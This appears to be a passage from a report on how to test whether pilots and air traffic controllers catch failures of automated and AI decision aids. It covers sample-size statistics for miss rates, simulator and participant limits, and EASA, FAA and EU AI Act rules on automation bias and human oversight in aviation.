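If all 12 controllers in an experiment notice a failure, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22 per cent. Even if controllers really missed 22 per cent of such failures, about one experiment in 20 would still record no misses.

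| Participants, all of whom catch the failure | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Showing that the miss rate is below 5 per cent therefore takes 59 participants with no misses, or 93 with one miss. A good aid could fail this test by chance. If controllers miss only 2 per cent of failures, the chance that all 59 catch theirs is about 30 per cent.

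Testing 12 controllers on five failures each would produce 60 results, but it would not be equivalent to testing 59 controllers once each. Only the first failure would surprise each controller, and one inattentive controller could account for several of the missed failures.

Comparing two aids takes even more people. If controllers miss 10 per cent of failures with one aid and 30 per cent with another, a study needs about 62 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can learn more from a smaller group by measuring how many seconds each person takes to notice the failure, because times contain more information than a count of misses. These times help to show which aid is better, but not that misses are rare.

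These figures also apply to only one kind of failure in one kind of traffic. If fifty-nine controllers notice that an aid has stopped working, we learn little about whether they would notice wrong advice.

### Students, professionals and real shifts

Few researchers can recruit 59 professionals. Navia and colleagues found it impracticable to recruit even 24, and knew of only three earlier eye-tracking studies with that many. Students are much easier to find, but two thirds of them failed to separate two aircraft. No control centre would accept that failure rate from its staff, so the students' miss rates cannot stand in for those of professionals.

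Comparisons between aids are probably safer. If a display hides information that people need, it hides it from both students and professionals. But even a comparison can mislead when it depends on knowledge that students lack. Without the aid's explanations, for example, students might not have rejected the suggestions that broke the altitude convention in the FAA's study. Experience can also be a disadvantage, because a controller may have come to trust an aid over years of correct advice, rather than the hour a student gets.

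Testing in a simulator can also change how many failures participants catch. They know that researchers are watching and suspect that something will go wrong, so they should catch more failures than they would at work. But they may also be using unfamiliar software in unusually heavy traffic, which should make them catch fewer. Without knowing which effect is larger, we cannot adjust a simulator's miss rate to predict the miss rate on a real shift.

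Operational records, such as those Wickens and colleagues used to study conflict alerts, avoid both problems. But they rarely show where a controller was looking, and a reliable aid doesn't fail often enough to provide many cases. A sensible approach would be to compare early designs with students, test the chosen design on professionals in a trial where the aid fails once unexpectedly, and keep checking operational records once the aid is in use.

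### Existing rules for the flight deck

Regulators had rules about human error before anyone proposed machine learning for cockpits. In Europe, the certification rule CS 25.1302 for large aeroplanes requires equipment, as far as practicable, to enable the crew to manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make when using it. EASA, the European regulator, cites this rule in its guidance on machine learning. Following an aid's wrong recommendation seems to be an error of this kind, whether or not the aid uses AI.

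CS 25.1302 excludes skill errors in flying the aeroplane by hand. If a crew notices an autopilot failure promptly but then flies badly after years of little practice, the problem is therefore mostly a matter for training rules. CS 25.1302 also does not cover controllers' equipment.

In the United States, aircraft manufacturers must show that a system performs its intended function and that any failures are mitigated to an acceptable level. The mitigation often relies partly on the pilot, so the safety case depends on an assumption about what the pilot will do.

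The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known example of such an assumption going wrong. Its MCAS software, which was not AI, could push the nose down because of a single false sensor reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the unwanted nose-down movement in a simulator, but without the false reading and the other alerts it would set off. Crews on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, faced the movement and the alerts together, and 346 people died. A test of how pilots respond to a failure is only useful if it reproduces what they would see and hear in the cockpit.

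### EASA's guidance on machine learning

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, is non-binding guidance for AI that assists a person (Level 1) or works with one as a team (Level 2). EASA expects commission errors to become more likely as AI moves from supporting decisions to sharing them. That is plausible, although Manzey and colleagues found no clear increase among students whose life-support aid automated more of the task.

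According to the paper, manufacturers should test designs with the broadest possible range of users and analyse the errors they are likely to make. For team-like systems, manufacturers should also run trials to show that the aid's representation of the situation matches the operator's awareness of it. If an AI system replaces one of two people, the new cross-checking procedures should be at least as effective as the old ones. This is a good principle, but the old procedures may not have been very effective, since working in pairs did not help Skitka's students.

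Four objectives deal with failures. The aid should:

- diagnose the failure and tell the user about it
- propose a solution, such as a backup system or a manual procedure
- help to carry out the solution once the user agrees
- tell the user that it keeps logs of failures for later analysis

These objectives suit an aid that can detect when it has stopped working. They offer much less protection when an aid malfunctions and its own checks find no fault, as happened on Turkish Airlines flight 1951.

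EASA says developers who cannot fully explain or verify a model may need a separate monitor that checks its output and hands over to a conventional backup. It also suggests letting users switch the function off so that wrong outputs don't distract them. Both precautions are sensible, but someone still has to test whether operators switch the function off in time.

### How the EU's automation bias clause reaches aviation

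Unlike most laws, the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, an article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, explains that providers must enable the overseers to be aware of this bias.

A provider could satisfy a duty to inform people without preventing many of their mistakes. In Skitka's study, an advance explanation reduced students' commission errors but not their omission errors.

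The Act largely leaves aviation to aviation law, so the clause does not apply directly to an autopilot or a conflict alert. But Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation to require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules about AI used as a safety component. Those requirements include the automation bias clause, so its effect on pilots and controllers will depend on how EASA and the Commission apply it in aviation rules.

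That work began in earnest on 10 November 2025, when EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that should maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and that the public had three months to comment. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal's requirements do not depend on a particular technology.

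The specifications were not yet in force in early December 2026. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules a decision on them for 2027. The plan also included a consultation in 2026 on adapting the rules to particular fields, such as air traffic management. When EASA (2026) described its recent work on AI to Asia-Pacific regulators in September, it did not mention a second proposal, so the consultation may be running late.

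The agency has been quicker to extend its guidance. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper. It adds "advanced automation", where the person may be somewhere else or not involved at all. Comments closed on 12 August.

### The FAA's roadmap

The first version of the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* dates from July 2024 and still appears to be current. It sets out a plan for developing approval methods but does not impose requirements. The FAA wants to use existing aviation rules wherever possible, start with low-risk uses, and approve models that stop learning before they enter service. It treats models that keep learning in service as a research problem.

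EASA and the FAA describe the relationship between people and AI differently. EASA calls it human-AI teaming and proposes an equivalent of crew resource management, the training that teaches pilots to work together. The FAA tells developers to treat AI as an algorithm and says that it cannot be a copilot or part of crew resource management. The FAA's language is better for keeping responsibility clear, but EASA's makes it easier to ask whether a person and an aid can predict each other's actions.

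The FAA also says that problems between people and automation are human factors problems, not AI problems, unless AI adds a new risk. This fits the evidence that people become less watchful with any reliable aid. However, learned systems could add such a risk, because airlines cannot teach pilots about malfunctions that nobody has identified. The roadmap says that pilots need a solid understanding of how their automation malfunctions, but also that engineers may be unable to identify how a learned system will misbehave.

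Progress towards approval has been slow. The FAA planned to publish its first position papers on particular uses of AI in early 2026 but gave no date for general guidance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) still described uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

The roadmap concentrates on aircraft and specifically excludes AI that makes airspace use more efficient, which is SMART's main purpose. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) provides research guidance for the FAA's own air traffic systems. Nadine Sarter, who ran the icing experiment, is a co-author. But the FAA is its own regulator, and the guidance does not oblige it to test a tool in any particular way.

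### Whether anyone must test people after a failure

The existing flight-deck rules come closest to requiring evidence of how people perform after an aid fails, because a manufacturer that relies on the crew to handle a failure must justify doing so. But CS 25.1302 sets no maximum miss rate or minimum number of participants, and neither does the FAA's roadmap. EASA's four objectives on failures cover what the aid should do, not how well the operator copes. EASA's summary of its 2025 proposal does not mention testing how people perform after a failure either.

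In its September paper, EASA wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations, and whether the validation evidence covers abnormal conditions. A regulator could turn those questions into a requirement by specifying, before a trial begins, which failures to test, how long people have to notice them and the highest acceptable miss rate. If that rate were 5 per cent, the trial would need to test each failure on at least 59 pilots or controllers who did not know it was coming.
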